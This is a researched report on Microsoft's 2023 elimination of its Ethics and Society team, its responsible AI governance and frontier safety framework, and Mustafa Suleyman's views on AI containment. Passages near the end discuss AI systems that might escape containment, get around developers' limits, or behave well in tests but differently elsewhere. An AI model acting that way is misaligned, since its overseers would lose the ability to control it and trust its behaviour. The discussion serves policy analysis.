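# Microsoft's 2023 AI ethics layoffs, Mustafa Suleyman's arrival in 2024, and the company's safety resources

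## What happened, and what counts as safety work at Microsoft?

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers foresee the harm their AI products might do. A year later it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Suleyman publicly warns about the technology he builds. In September 2026 he raised the prospect of AI that rivals people, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). Hiring him could mean that Microsoft had changed its mind about safety, or it could mean very little, since the team it closed and the dangers he talks about belong to different kinds of work. It remains unclear whether his arrival changed the share of Microsoft's staff, money, computing power and decision-making authority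 that goes to safety.

### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: The Ethics and Society team was at its largest, with roughly 30 employees, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.
- 2021: Microsoft and OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release.
- October 2022: Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups, which left about seven people.
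- 6 March 2023: Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.
- July 2023: Microsoft published voluntary safety commitments that it had made at the White House. In the same year it founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
- March 2024: Suleyman joined as head of the new Microsoft AI division.
- May 2024: Microsoft and fifteen other AI organisations made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises with government backing. Microsoft also published its first annual report on responsible AI.
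- February 2025: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out, a policy for assessing and limiting dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. It tracked three of them: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy.
- September 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership.
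- November 2025: Microsoft AI announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, whose job is to build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.
- February 2026: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) replaced the first version and added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list.
- September 2026: Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) came out on the first of the month. In an interview two weeks later, which Herrera (2026) recounts in *Microsoft AI chief*, Suleyman called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are.
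- 1 December 2026: The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) carried Suleyman's statement to the news site Axios that companies should not build AI they cannot align. To align an AI system is to make its aims and behaviour match what people intend.

### How Microsoft organises responsible AI

Microsoft uses the term "responsible AI" for its work on six principles it adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Ethics and Society team did the part of that work closest to product design. Platformer counted three other groups still working on AI risk after the team was gone. The main parts of the current structure date from 2017 to 2020, well before Suleyman arrived.

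The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft established in 2019, writes the company's AI policies and runs its Sensitive Use reviews. Its main policy is the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for building AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must report a use of AI for review when its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Reviewers then work through the risks with the product team and give it requirements specific to the project. Especially high-impact cases also go to a panel of specialists from research, policy and engineering.

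Aether, an advisory committee formed in 2017, contributes research on topics such as fairness, privacy, security and how people work with AI. The AI Red Team, formed in 2018, attacks the company's AI systems to find failures before release. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), this team operates independently of the product teams and takes on the highest-risk systems and models. Its independence matters because product teams have launch dates to meet. Product teams also run their own attacks, with tools and guidance from expert testers.

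Most of the daily work happens inside the divisions. Each has a responsible AI corporate vice president, who answers for its compliance with the rules. A division lead runs the process and keeps the vice president informed, and a network of "champions" helps colleagues apply the Standard to their work. The vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The Council meets quarterly to oversee progress across the company. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the board of directors sit above the Council. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular reports and gives guidance.

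The clearest personal reporting line runs from the Office of Responsible AI to the president. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that she reports to Smith. The people who write the rules can therefore reach the president without going through a product division, while the champions who help apply the rules work inside the product groups. Scott's position is more awkward because he co-leads the Council, yet a vice president named him and Nadella as the source of pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers fast, according to Platformer, which obtained a recording of the internal meeting. Executives of that rank can enforce a decision, but it is hard to know from outside how often they have chosen caution over a launch.

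Microsoft AI likely has a seat on the Council, but this is also unconfirmed. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the members as corporate vice presidents "representing all areas of the business", which should include Suleyman's division, but the account of the Council names only Smith and Scott. The company's rules do apply to the division. The same report presents several of the division's models, including the image generator MAI-Image-2 and the general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1, as examples of how pre-release review works. Being subject to review doesn't necessarily give the division much say over the rules.

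### Responsible AI and catastrophic-risk safety

Most harms that Sensitive Use reviewers see are ordinary in scale. In 2023, Microsoft's reviewers noticed that a chatbot could give realistic but false answers to questions outside its source documents. A workplace benefits chatbot, for example, might make something up about an employee's performance. The remedies were similarly modest: telling the chatbot which questions to answer, tying its answers to the right documents, and keeping private data separate. This kind of harm falls on identifiable people and depends heavily on where and how an employer uses the product.

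Catastrophic-risk safety is work to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as weapons misuse or loss of human control. A typical question is whether a new model would significantly help someone develop and deploy a biological weapon. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft first runs benchmark tests of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, as an early warning. If the model performs at the frontier, evaluators test for the dangerous capability itself. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by training it further on the task or connecting it to tools, since a malicious user might do the same. They then rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating calls for further review and safeguards before deployment, and Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

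Microsoft makes much the same distinction in the framework, which covers only capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety at scale. It leaves other risks, including those that vary with culture, law and setting of use, to its broader AI governance programme. However, the two kinds of work are not neatly divided between departments. The framework is part of the broader programme, and both kinds of work need people who can test models. A published total for "responsible AI" staff may therefore include people who work on chatbot errors and people who study weapons risks, in unknown proportions.

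A company can cut responsible AI work while expanding catastrophic-risk work, or the reverse, because the two require different skills and face different pressures. The Ethics and Society team employed engineers, designers and philosophers, and its concerns included AI tools that imitate the style of living artists. Closing such a team doesn't change the number of specialists who test models for help with pathogens. If Microsoft had replaced seven designers with seven biosecurity experts, its headcount would have stayed the same, but its responsible AI work would have shrunk and its catastrophic-risk work would have grown. Responsible AI work can also grow separately, when new consumer products or laws bring in reviewers who never look at a frontier model. The 2023 layoffs are therefore weak evidence about Microsoft's attention to catastrophic risk, and Suleyman's warnings about superhuman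 AI are weak evidence about its attention to fairness or privacy.

### OpenAI's models and the Deployment Safety Board

For most of this period, the frontier models in Microsoft's products came from OpenAI, its partner since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and the companies' agreement allowed each to sell the resulting technology independently. This let Microsoft put some of the world's most capable models into its search engine, programming assistant and cloud services without developing equivalents itself. Platformer reported that by March 2023 Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market taken from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

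This arrangement also divided the safety work. OpenAI researched alignment and ran the first tests of new models, while Microsoft concentrated on what happened once a model was in a product. In a response to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) advised reading its answers alongside OpenAI's for a full account of the safeguards. A small catastrophic-risk staff at Microsoft in those years could reflect this division as easily as neglect.

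The two companies worked together through the Deployment Safety Board. They had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in further products. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft then conducted its own review of how the model worked inside a particular product, where it could add safeguards such as content filters and measure their effect.

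Microsoft says that the board's procedures date to 2021, before any law required them, and that several models went through the process, including GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the Bing search chatbot. In October 2023, seven months after the Ethics and Society team ended, Microsoft still described the board as active. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of safety work, since the company had closed a product-ethics team but kept a review of frontier models. The strictness of that review is harder to judge, because the description is Microsoft's own and mentions no release that the board delayed or refused.

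When Microsoft trains a model by itself, it has no partner to do the alignment research and early testing. Since creating the superintelligence team, the company has had to do more of that work with its own resources.

### Safety allocation

Safety allocation means the share of a company's staff, money, computing power and decision-making authority that goes to safety work. For staff, money and computing power, it is the amount devoted to safety divided by the total. If the safety staff grows by 10 per cent while the whole AI workforce doubles, the safety share of staff falls by 45 per cent, even if the company accurately reports its safety hiring. A fair comparison between two dates also needs the same definition of safety work at both.

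Microsoft has been most open about staff. It reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023 and over 400 a year later, and both times it said how many did so full time. These figures do not separate out catastrophic-risk safety, and they come without the number of people building AI products, which is needed to calculate the fraction.

Microsoft appears never to have published a total for its spending on safety or for the computing power it sets aside for safety work. Computing power matters separately from money because safety researchers who want to test or retrain a large model need the same scarce chips as the teams building the next one. The sums in the company's reports are poor substitutes for these totals. For example, in 2024 Microsoft reported a pledge of $20 million in cloud-computing credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme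 that gives academics access to computing. Some of the research may concern safety, but the programme is for AI research in general.

Authority depends on who can stop a release, to whom that person reports, and how often anyone has used the power, so a percentage can't capture it. Microsoft discloses a good deal about the formal arrangements (the Council, the line to the board, the independence of the Red Team, and the promise to pause) but much less about how the power works in practice. According to its 2026 report, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. It sorts the Sensitive Use cases by type of technology and by customers' industry but not by outcome, so a reader cannot tell how many products the reviewers changed, delayed or turned down.

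## Why did Microsoft eliminate its Ethics and Society team?

Microsoft broke up most of its Ethics and Society team in October 2022 because its leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to the executive who explained the decision to the staff. It laid off the remaining members on 6 March 2023, during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs. Microsoft's public explanation was that ethics specialists do more good inside product teams than in a separate group.

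The October reorganisation cut more of the team than the layoffs that made the news, leaving about seven people in a team that had once had about 30. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft, so the company kept much of their expertise, but those who stayed on the team found that they were too few to carry out their plans.

### What the team did

Mira Lane, a designer and former software developer, led the team. She said in TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* that when Microsoft's AI and research group offered her a job managing designers, she accepted on the condition that the work include ethics. The team took its later form around April 2018. Arathi Sethumadhavan, who led its user research, said in a 2020 interview, PolicyViz's *Episode #185*, that it included researchers, designers, project managers and engineers.

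Much of the team's work was helping product designers apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI issued, such as fairness and transparency. Designers often couldn't see what these meant for their products. A former employee told Platformer that the team's job was to show them, and "to create rules in areas where there were none".

The team worked alongside the engineers while a product was still taking shape. Lane gave the example of a meeting-room device that recognised who was present and transcribed what they said. Her researchers interviewed people about it and found that a recording device changes how people behave in a meeting, and that the effect is larger for women, minorities and junior staff. They took these findings to the product team and worked on a design that put privacy first and let people choose whether to take part. In such projects the team typically offered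 several alternative designs, and it expected product teams that disagreed to answer with evidence. Lane admitted that some product teams didn't always enjoy this.

The team also made tools that product staff could use themselves. The best known is Judgment Call, a role-playing card game. Players pick a product and list the people it could affect, including those who will never use it. They then draw cards that assign a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, according to UXP2 Lab's *Judgment Call The Game*. Using these, they write a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view. Lane's example was a woman who gives her car's voice-recognition system one star because she had to shout at it. A complaint like this gives engineers a specific fault to look for, such as a system that works worse for women's voices.

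Judgment Call became part of a public "responsible innovation toolkit", which the team's leader introduced in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*. The toolkit also included Harms Modeling, an exercise in which a product team lists the ways its technology could hurt people and rates each by factors such as severity and likelihood. A third practice, Community Jury, brought a product's makers together with the people it would affect for up to three hours, with a neutral moderator.

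The team's advice sometimes changed a product substantially. Custom Voice, a Microsoft service, could copy someone's voice from 500 to 1,000 recorded phrases and make it say things the person never had. The team spoke to voice actors, whose jobs the service might threaten. Microsoft decided to offer it only to companies it had vetted, and required them to obtain the actors' written consent, according to Brown Alumni Magazine (2020). When one company asked to recreate the voices of dead people, the team decided against it because the dead could not have known this would be possible, let alone agreed to it.

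### The October 2022 reorganisation

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 that generative AI was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to a New York Times investigation that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The reorganisation followed within months.

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the Ethics and Society team in a meeting that there was "very very high" pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, to customers "at a very high speed", according to audio obtained by Platformer. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation.

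Some staff objected. One asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always been deeply concerned about Microsoft's negative effects on society, which the employee called significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. He added that the employee couldn't see what he saw from his position, and was probably better off for it. When staff asked about the team's future, he said it was evolving and would not go away. He said product teams would take on more of the ethics work, and the central hub would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities.

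The recording is strong evidence about October, because Montgomery was speaking privately to the people affected and had little reason to invent a motive that made his superiors look careless. It is weaker evidence about the layoffs in March, since he was assuring the staff at the time that the team would survive.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, after the October decision, so the rush that followed can't explain that decision. The rush did add to the pressure on the people who stayed. According to the Times article, they joined daily meetings with the group racing to launch the Bing chatbot, and in December Montgomery emailed them that their work was still vital and that more teams would need their help. After the chatbot came out in February 2023, they recorded their remaining concerns: users could become too dependent on it, its wrong answers could mislead them, and some might believe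 it was human.

On 6 March, the remaining members were told to join a video call with Montgomery for a "business critical update", where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. One employee told Platformer that this left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk. Some executives thought delay was more dangerous. In an email the same month, the Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Nothing directly connects his email to the layoffs, but it is consistent with the pressure Montgomery had described.

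### Microsoft's explanation

Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, gave the company's fullest explanation in a post for Microsoft on 1 May 2023, eight weeks after the layoffs. She wrote that in the previous year the company had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4. It had also moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist knowledge. Microsoft then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder" of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people.

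Crampton explained the decision by writing that Microsoft had learned from experience that a single team or discipline in charge of ethical AI "was not going to meet our objectives". The company had instead spread the work across its business groups, as it already did for privacy, security and accessibility. She cited the nearly 350 people working on responsible AI as evidence of its investment.

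Crampton and Montgomery agree that specialists moved from a central group into product teams in October, but they give different reasons for the move. Crampton described a lesson about organisation, while Montgomery described orders to move fast. Both could be true, since a product team can probably get advice faster from a colleague than from a separate group with its own priorities. Montgomery's explanation deserves more weight, though, because he gave it at the time and in private, while Crampton was answering public criticism.

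Crampton's argument also explains the October transfers much better than the March layoffs, because transferring people into product teams spreads their knowledge through the company and laying them off does not. Microsoft could have transferred the last seven too, and Crampton didn't say why it laid them off instead.

Cost-cutting probably explains much of the difference. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, noted that large technology companies were cutting staff and that seemingly redundant roles were an obvious target. Twitter had cut its own ethical AI team the previous November (Fortune, 2023). By March, Microsoft had already moved most of the Ethics and Society staff and some of their duties elsewhere, which made the remaining jobs look redundant. Most likely, the push for speed broke up the team in October, and the company-wide layoffs then eliminated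 what remained.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn written descriptions into pictures. Testing had shown that a simple prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works", so anyone could get a convincing imitation without paying the artist. The team also warned that artists' complaints and a hostile public reaction could damage Microsoft's brand.

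The team also objected that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their work, and that many didn't know such models existed. OpenAI had changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to say that someone who had typed a prompt fully owned an image that replicated another person's work.

The team's proposed remedies included blocking prompts that contained the names of living artists, which would have removed the easiest way to produce an imitation. The team also suggested that Microsoft build a marketplace offering an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name, so that some people looking for imitations would buy originals instead.

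Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that its responsible AI staff had done additional work because of the memo. The two accounts could both be true, since Microsoft could have rejected the main proposals and made smaller changes.

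The company's announcements reveal little about what those changes were. In *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun*, Ben-Zur listed the safeguards at launch: filters against violent, adult and political images, a ban on showing the prompt's text in the image, and the possible distortion of faces. None of these would stop someone from copying a painter's style. According to Artnet News, Microsoft advised users at the time to include an art style to emulate.

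Microsoft opened the tool to English-language users worldwide on 21 March 2023, fifteen days after it eliminated the team. Its announcement, *Create images with your words* (2023), described controls on harmful images and an icon marking each picture as AI-made, but again did not mention protecting artists. But Microsoft had held back the wide release for five months. In *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search, wrote that one reason was to test and learn about the implications for responsible AI. The others were commercial or technical: the company expected a better model from OpenAI and had found that the tool fitted well into the new Bing chatbot.

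Artists did get one form of protection. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted the tool's help page, which let living artists report their names so that Microsoft could limit the images associated with those names. If this option existed in October 2022, it may be one of the modifications Microsoft meant. It was still available in June 2026, when Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* extended it to celebrities and organisations. This is much weaker than the team's proposal, because artists have to discover the tool and ask for protection, and even then Microsoft promises only to limit the images.

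Blocking artists' names was technically possible. Microsoft already used blocklists against offensive prompts, according to its launch text, reposted as *Image Creator now live for Microsoft Bing and soon in Microsoft Edge*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tweaks Bing AI tool amid concerns over Disney logo misuse* reports that Microsoft later blocked the word "Disney" for a time, after users made realistic film posters with Disney's logo. A complete list of living artists would have been much harder to compile, and users could still have described a style without naming anyone. Even so, Microsoft could have started with the best-known names and added others on request.

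### A central team or specialists in product teams

The best argument for embedding specialists is scale. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) reports that Microsoft had more than 145,000 employees when the Forum studied its methods, and a team of 30 could work closely with only a few of their products. Lane saw this problem herself and wanted every engineer to ask who would use a product and what could go wrong, because otherwise only "small pockets" of people would discuss it. Embedded specialists also know their product well and hear about decisions early, when changes are easy to make. And managers can't treat ethics as someone else's job if it belongs to their product team.

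A central team has more independence than an embedded specialist, who usually answers to a manager with a launch date to meet and so finds it harder to recommend a delay. It can also compare products and apply the same standard to each. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles through its organisation, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

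Lane thought a company needs both levels. A corporate committee alone could produce public relations, she believed, while engineering teams alone could drift away from the company's principles. The Ethics and Society team sat between the two. It was more central than the product teams, but it belonged to an engineering organisation and depended on others to write company-wide policy. After the closure, Microsoft still had people who wrote the rules and product groups that were supposed to follow them, but it had fewer specialists to help those groups understand the rules. Crampton's objection to relying on a single team therefore doesn't apply to Lane's view, because she had never proposed relying on one.

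The Image Creator memo partly supports the case for a central team, because the team found a serious problem, tested it and reported it in writing. An embedded researcher could have found the same problem, but might have had to report it to the manager responsible for the launch. The memo also shows the weakness of a central team that can only advise, because Microsoft did not adopt the main proposals even though the team probably still had most of its members when it wrote them. Microsoft says it responded to the memo before the October launch, so the team wrote it around the time of the reorganisation or earlier.

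Custom Voice turned out very differently, although the same team advised on it. Sethumadhavan told PolicyViz that the team made a formal agreement with the leaders of each product group it worked with, and that their strong support helped immensely. It also helped that Custom Voice was a service for businesses, which Microsoft could vet one at a time. Image Creator was a free tool for the public, and it launched just as Nadella was pushing AI into every product. Commercial pressure and the support of product leaders probably mattered more in these two cases than the team's place in the organisation.

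Evidence from this period doesn't show that embedding specialists in product teams worked much better. The last members of the team met daily with the Bing group for months and still had serious concerns after the chatbot launched. This is limited evidence, because only a few people were involved and their deadline was unusually tight. Crampton told the Times that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results.

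Google kept its central reviewers but had similar trouble. In March 2023, two of them recommended blocking the release of Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process, and Google released Bard that month. Gennai said the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to launch an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the document. In Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), current and former staff said Google had told people responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of its generative AI tools.

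A central team may therefore be better at finding problems, and embedded specialists may be better placed to fix them, but neither can do much if executives are determined to launch a product. Microsoft's written rules had the same weakness. Five current and former employees told the Times that the company did not consistently enforce or follow the guidelines from its Office of Responsible AI.

Bryson's worry about stability is harder to test because it concerns what happens over years. Part of the team's work has lasted. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* page for software developers still described the game Judgment Call, Harms Modeling and Community Jury. By May 2026, Microsoft had removed Judgment Call and Community Jury from the page, leaving only Harms Modeling. Its product teams may still use the other two internally.

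## What did Suleyman believe about AI risk, and what was he hired to do?

A year after closing its Ethics and Society team, Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman, who had just written a book about the dangers of AI, in charge of its consumer AI products. In 2023, Suleyman worried mostly that powerful technology would spread to anyone who wanted it, and he thought governments would have to prevent this. Microsoft hired him to build products, and the memo announcing his appointment listed no specific safety duty.

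### *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. The wave is AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Suleyman thinks its main danger is that small groups or even single people could gain powers that only states used to have. Kirkus Reviews cited the book's example of a disgruntled person using off-the-shelf AI to make an unstoppable virus. The book also warns of disrupted financial markets and floods of disinformation. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay that restates the argument, adds immense cyberattacks and job losses to these dangers.

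Suleyman's answer is containment, which he defines in *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an excerpt from the book, as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. He thinks this is hard because useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and, fifty years later, about a thousand. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after he invented the automobile, but a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Inventors also can't foresee what people will do with their inventions. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but most people just wanted to play music.

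Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to his argument, since few countries have them and none has used one in war since 1945. Suleyman calls them a partial and uneasy exception because of the many accidents and close calls. They still weaken his argument, because governments have slowed their spread for decades by controlling scarce materials. The most advanced AI depends on scarce chips, and Suleyman wants governments to use this "choke point" to delay its spread. The delay may be short, since models are shrinking. In September 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast on global risks, that people could now match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with models about a hundredth of its size.

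The book proposes ten steps towards containment. According to Mitcham and Fuchs's review, the first is far more money for safety engineering, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the second is audits to check that safety measures work. Suleyman also wants companies to employ their critics, and countries to sign treaties. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he argued that governments should license powerful AI, as they do aircraft, and said he would rather "act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate late. In an NPR interview carried by KALW (2023), he called for the precautionary principle and "proactive intervention" by strong governments.

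Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law should require companies to submit to audits of their models' size, and that no model should be allowed to make it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also wanted to keep AI out of electioneering, even though this would deprive voters of some useful information.

Diplomatic Courier's reviewer doubted that containment would survive political inertia and rivalry between countries. Suleyman largely grants this in his essay, where he calls uncontrolled spread the default throughout history and containment only a first step. He was also wary of too much control, and told 80,000 Hours that authoritarian misuse of centralised power was as bad as the chaos he feared from the spread of power.

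### DeepMind and Inflection

Suleyman's interest in safety goes back at least to the founding of DeepMind. He told the business podcast Masters of Scale that the company's 2010 business plan promised to "ethically and safely" build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

Suleyman's main safety project at DeepMind was to give outsiders some oversight of the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected and a charter that included the safe development of AGI.

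Suleyman also spent two years helping set up an external ethics council at Google. Its nine members had no legal power to block a technology and could see only what the company showed them. The council collapsed within a week of its announcement, after protests over the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in the DeepMind plan.

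Suleyman gave this account himself, to 80,000 Hours while promoting his book, but it is mostly about failure. It suggests that he cared about who had authority over AI as well as how engineers built it. He said he found the work painful because "power doesn't want that". When the interviewer asked what laboratories could realistically do instead, he said he was stuck, though he liked the idea of hiring security consultants to test models and report publicly on whether they met standards.

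In 2022 Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, which made a companion chatbot called Pi. He set the company up as a public benefit corporation, whose legal purpose includes more than profit. He said Inflection was deliberately not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. He also said it was "not an AGI company" and was not trying to build a superintelligence. Pi's engineers, he said, had made safety and good behaviour their first priority.

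Inflection was nevertheless building one of the world's largest supercomputers. It had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training models in September 2023 and expected to have 22,000 by December. 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman whether this would speed up the race that, in his book, he wanted to slow down. He replied that other companies would build such models whatever he did, and that taking part gave him influence, for example over the voluntary commitments Inflection and six other companies had made at the White House. He also thought people could make progress on safety only by working with the latest models.

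The point about working with the latest models is fairly convincing, because researchers can't study a model's failures without access to it. But they can have access without starting another company to compete at the frontier. His claim that staying out "certainly" wouldn't make dangerous models less likely is weaker, because every company can say the same, and if they all act on it, none of them slows down.

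### Nadella's memo of March 2024

In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella told employees on 19 March 2024 that Microsoft AI would focus on advancing Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its "other consumer AI products and research". Suleyman would be Microsoft AI's chief executive, report to Nadella and join the company's senior leadership team. Karén Simonyan, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, became chief scientist, and several of their colleagues also joined.

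The memo divided responsibility for AI among several executives and left the rest of the company as it was:

| Area | Responsible after the memo |
|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser | Suleyman |
| The GenAI team and consumer AI research | Suleyman |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365, the office software | Rajesh Jha, "partnering closely" with Suleyman |
| Company-wide AI strategy, system architecture and partnerships | Kevin Scott |
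| AI policy and Sensitive Use reviews | Office of Responsible AI, under Brad Smith (unchanged) |
| The foundation models on which Microsoft built its products | OpenAI, with Microsoft supplying infrastructure |

Nothing in the memo makes Suleyman responsible for safety beyond his own products. It does not mention the Office of Responsible AI, the AI Red Team or catastrophic risk. Nadella mentioned safety once, in the last lines, where he hoped that Microsoft would bring the benefits of AI to everyone "safely and responsibly". He was more specific about speed, writing that the new talent would let the company "accelerate our pace yet again". He praised Suleyman as a founder, visionary and "product maker", but did not mention his book or his work on ethics.

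Beyond the duties described in the announcement, Suleyman had some responsibility for safety because he ran a division. His products had to follow the Responsible AI Standard, and he could decide how much of his staff's time went to testing them. He could also raise concerns directly with Nadella. But he had no evident authority over the company's AI rules or the people who enforced them. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also limited his scope for catastrophic-risk work. It barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

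In the memo, Nadella described Suleyman's job as building better consumer products quickly. Nadella may have valued Suleyman's caution privately, but the memo doesn't support the idea that Microsoft hired him to make its AI safer.

### What he has said since

Suleyman publicly became more ambitious and more alarmed about AI once Microsoft was free to build frontier models. In November 2025 he announced a team to build superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) described this as AI that goes far beyond human performance. Fortune asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation. Suleyman said Sacks was "totally right" that the United States should accelerate, and that companies should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us".

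The constraints he had in mind were mostly about control. He told Axios that superintelligence must be "subservient to humans" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Although it is possible to move fast without racing anyone, this is hard to reconcile with going as fast as possible because it is "critical for America", since a country's need to stay ahead is a reason to race.

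A month later, he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*, 2025). The fuller text of the interview contains a stricter promise, that Microsoft would not work on such a system until it could prove the system would remain safe (Bloomberg, 2025). He admitted that it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain or align something so much more powerful than people. On BBC radio that month, he called fear "healthy and necessary" (The National, 2025).

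In a LinkedIn post on 9 January 2026, he argued that the industry was wrong to work on alignment before containment. Business Chief's *Inside CEO Mustafa Suleyman’s Vision for Microsoft AI* quoted him as writing that the two are not "interchangeable or a package deal". The news report *Microsoft AI CEO* explained that containment means enforcing limits on what an AI system is able to do. Those limits would prevent a system from doing harm even if it tried, whereas an aligned system would be able to do harm but would not try to.

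The case for putting containment first is that a model's limits can be easier to check than its aims. An engineer can test whether a model can reach the internet, but a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere. But useful AI agents need access to the internet, other software and people, and each kind of access weakens the limits. A system much more capable than its developers might also find ways around them, so containment is likely to work best on less capable systems, which need it least.

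Suleyman had also changed what he meant by "containment". In 2023 and 2024, he mainly meant that society would use laws, treaties and public pressure to control a technology and its spread. His 2024 essay said containment was not "a matter of putting AI into a sealed box", except for a few things such as rogue AI malware. By 2026 he was using the word for something much closer to a sealed box, which developers can build themselves.

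His warnings became more dramatic in September 2026, when he called AI that might rival people a potential "new silicon species" (Eastern Eye, *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman*, 2026). Three years earlier he had told Axios that people should treat AI as a "regular invention" and stop mystifying it. He also criticized Anthropic, saying that the way it trained its AI model Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026). He objected to treating AI as if it were conscious. *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines* (Christopher, 2026) connects this objection with the question of whether AI should have rights. It probably also relates to control, because people would find it harder to switch off a machine they thought could suffer.

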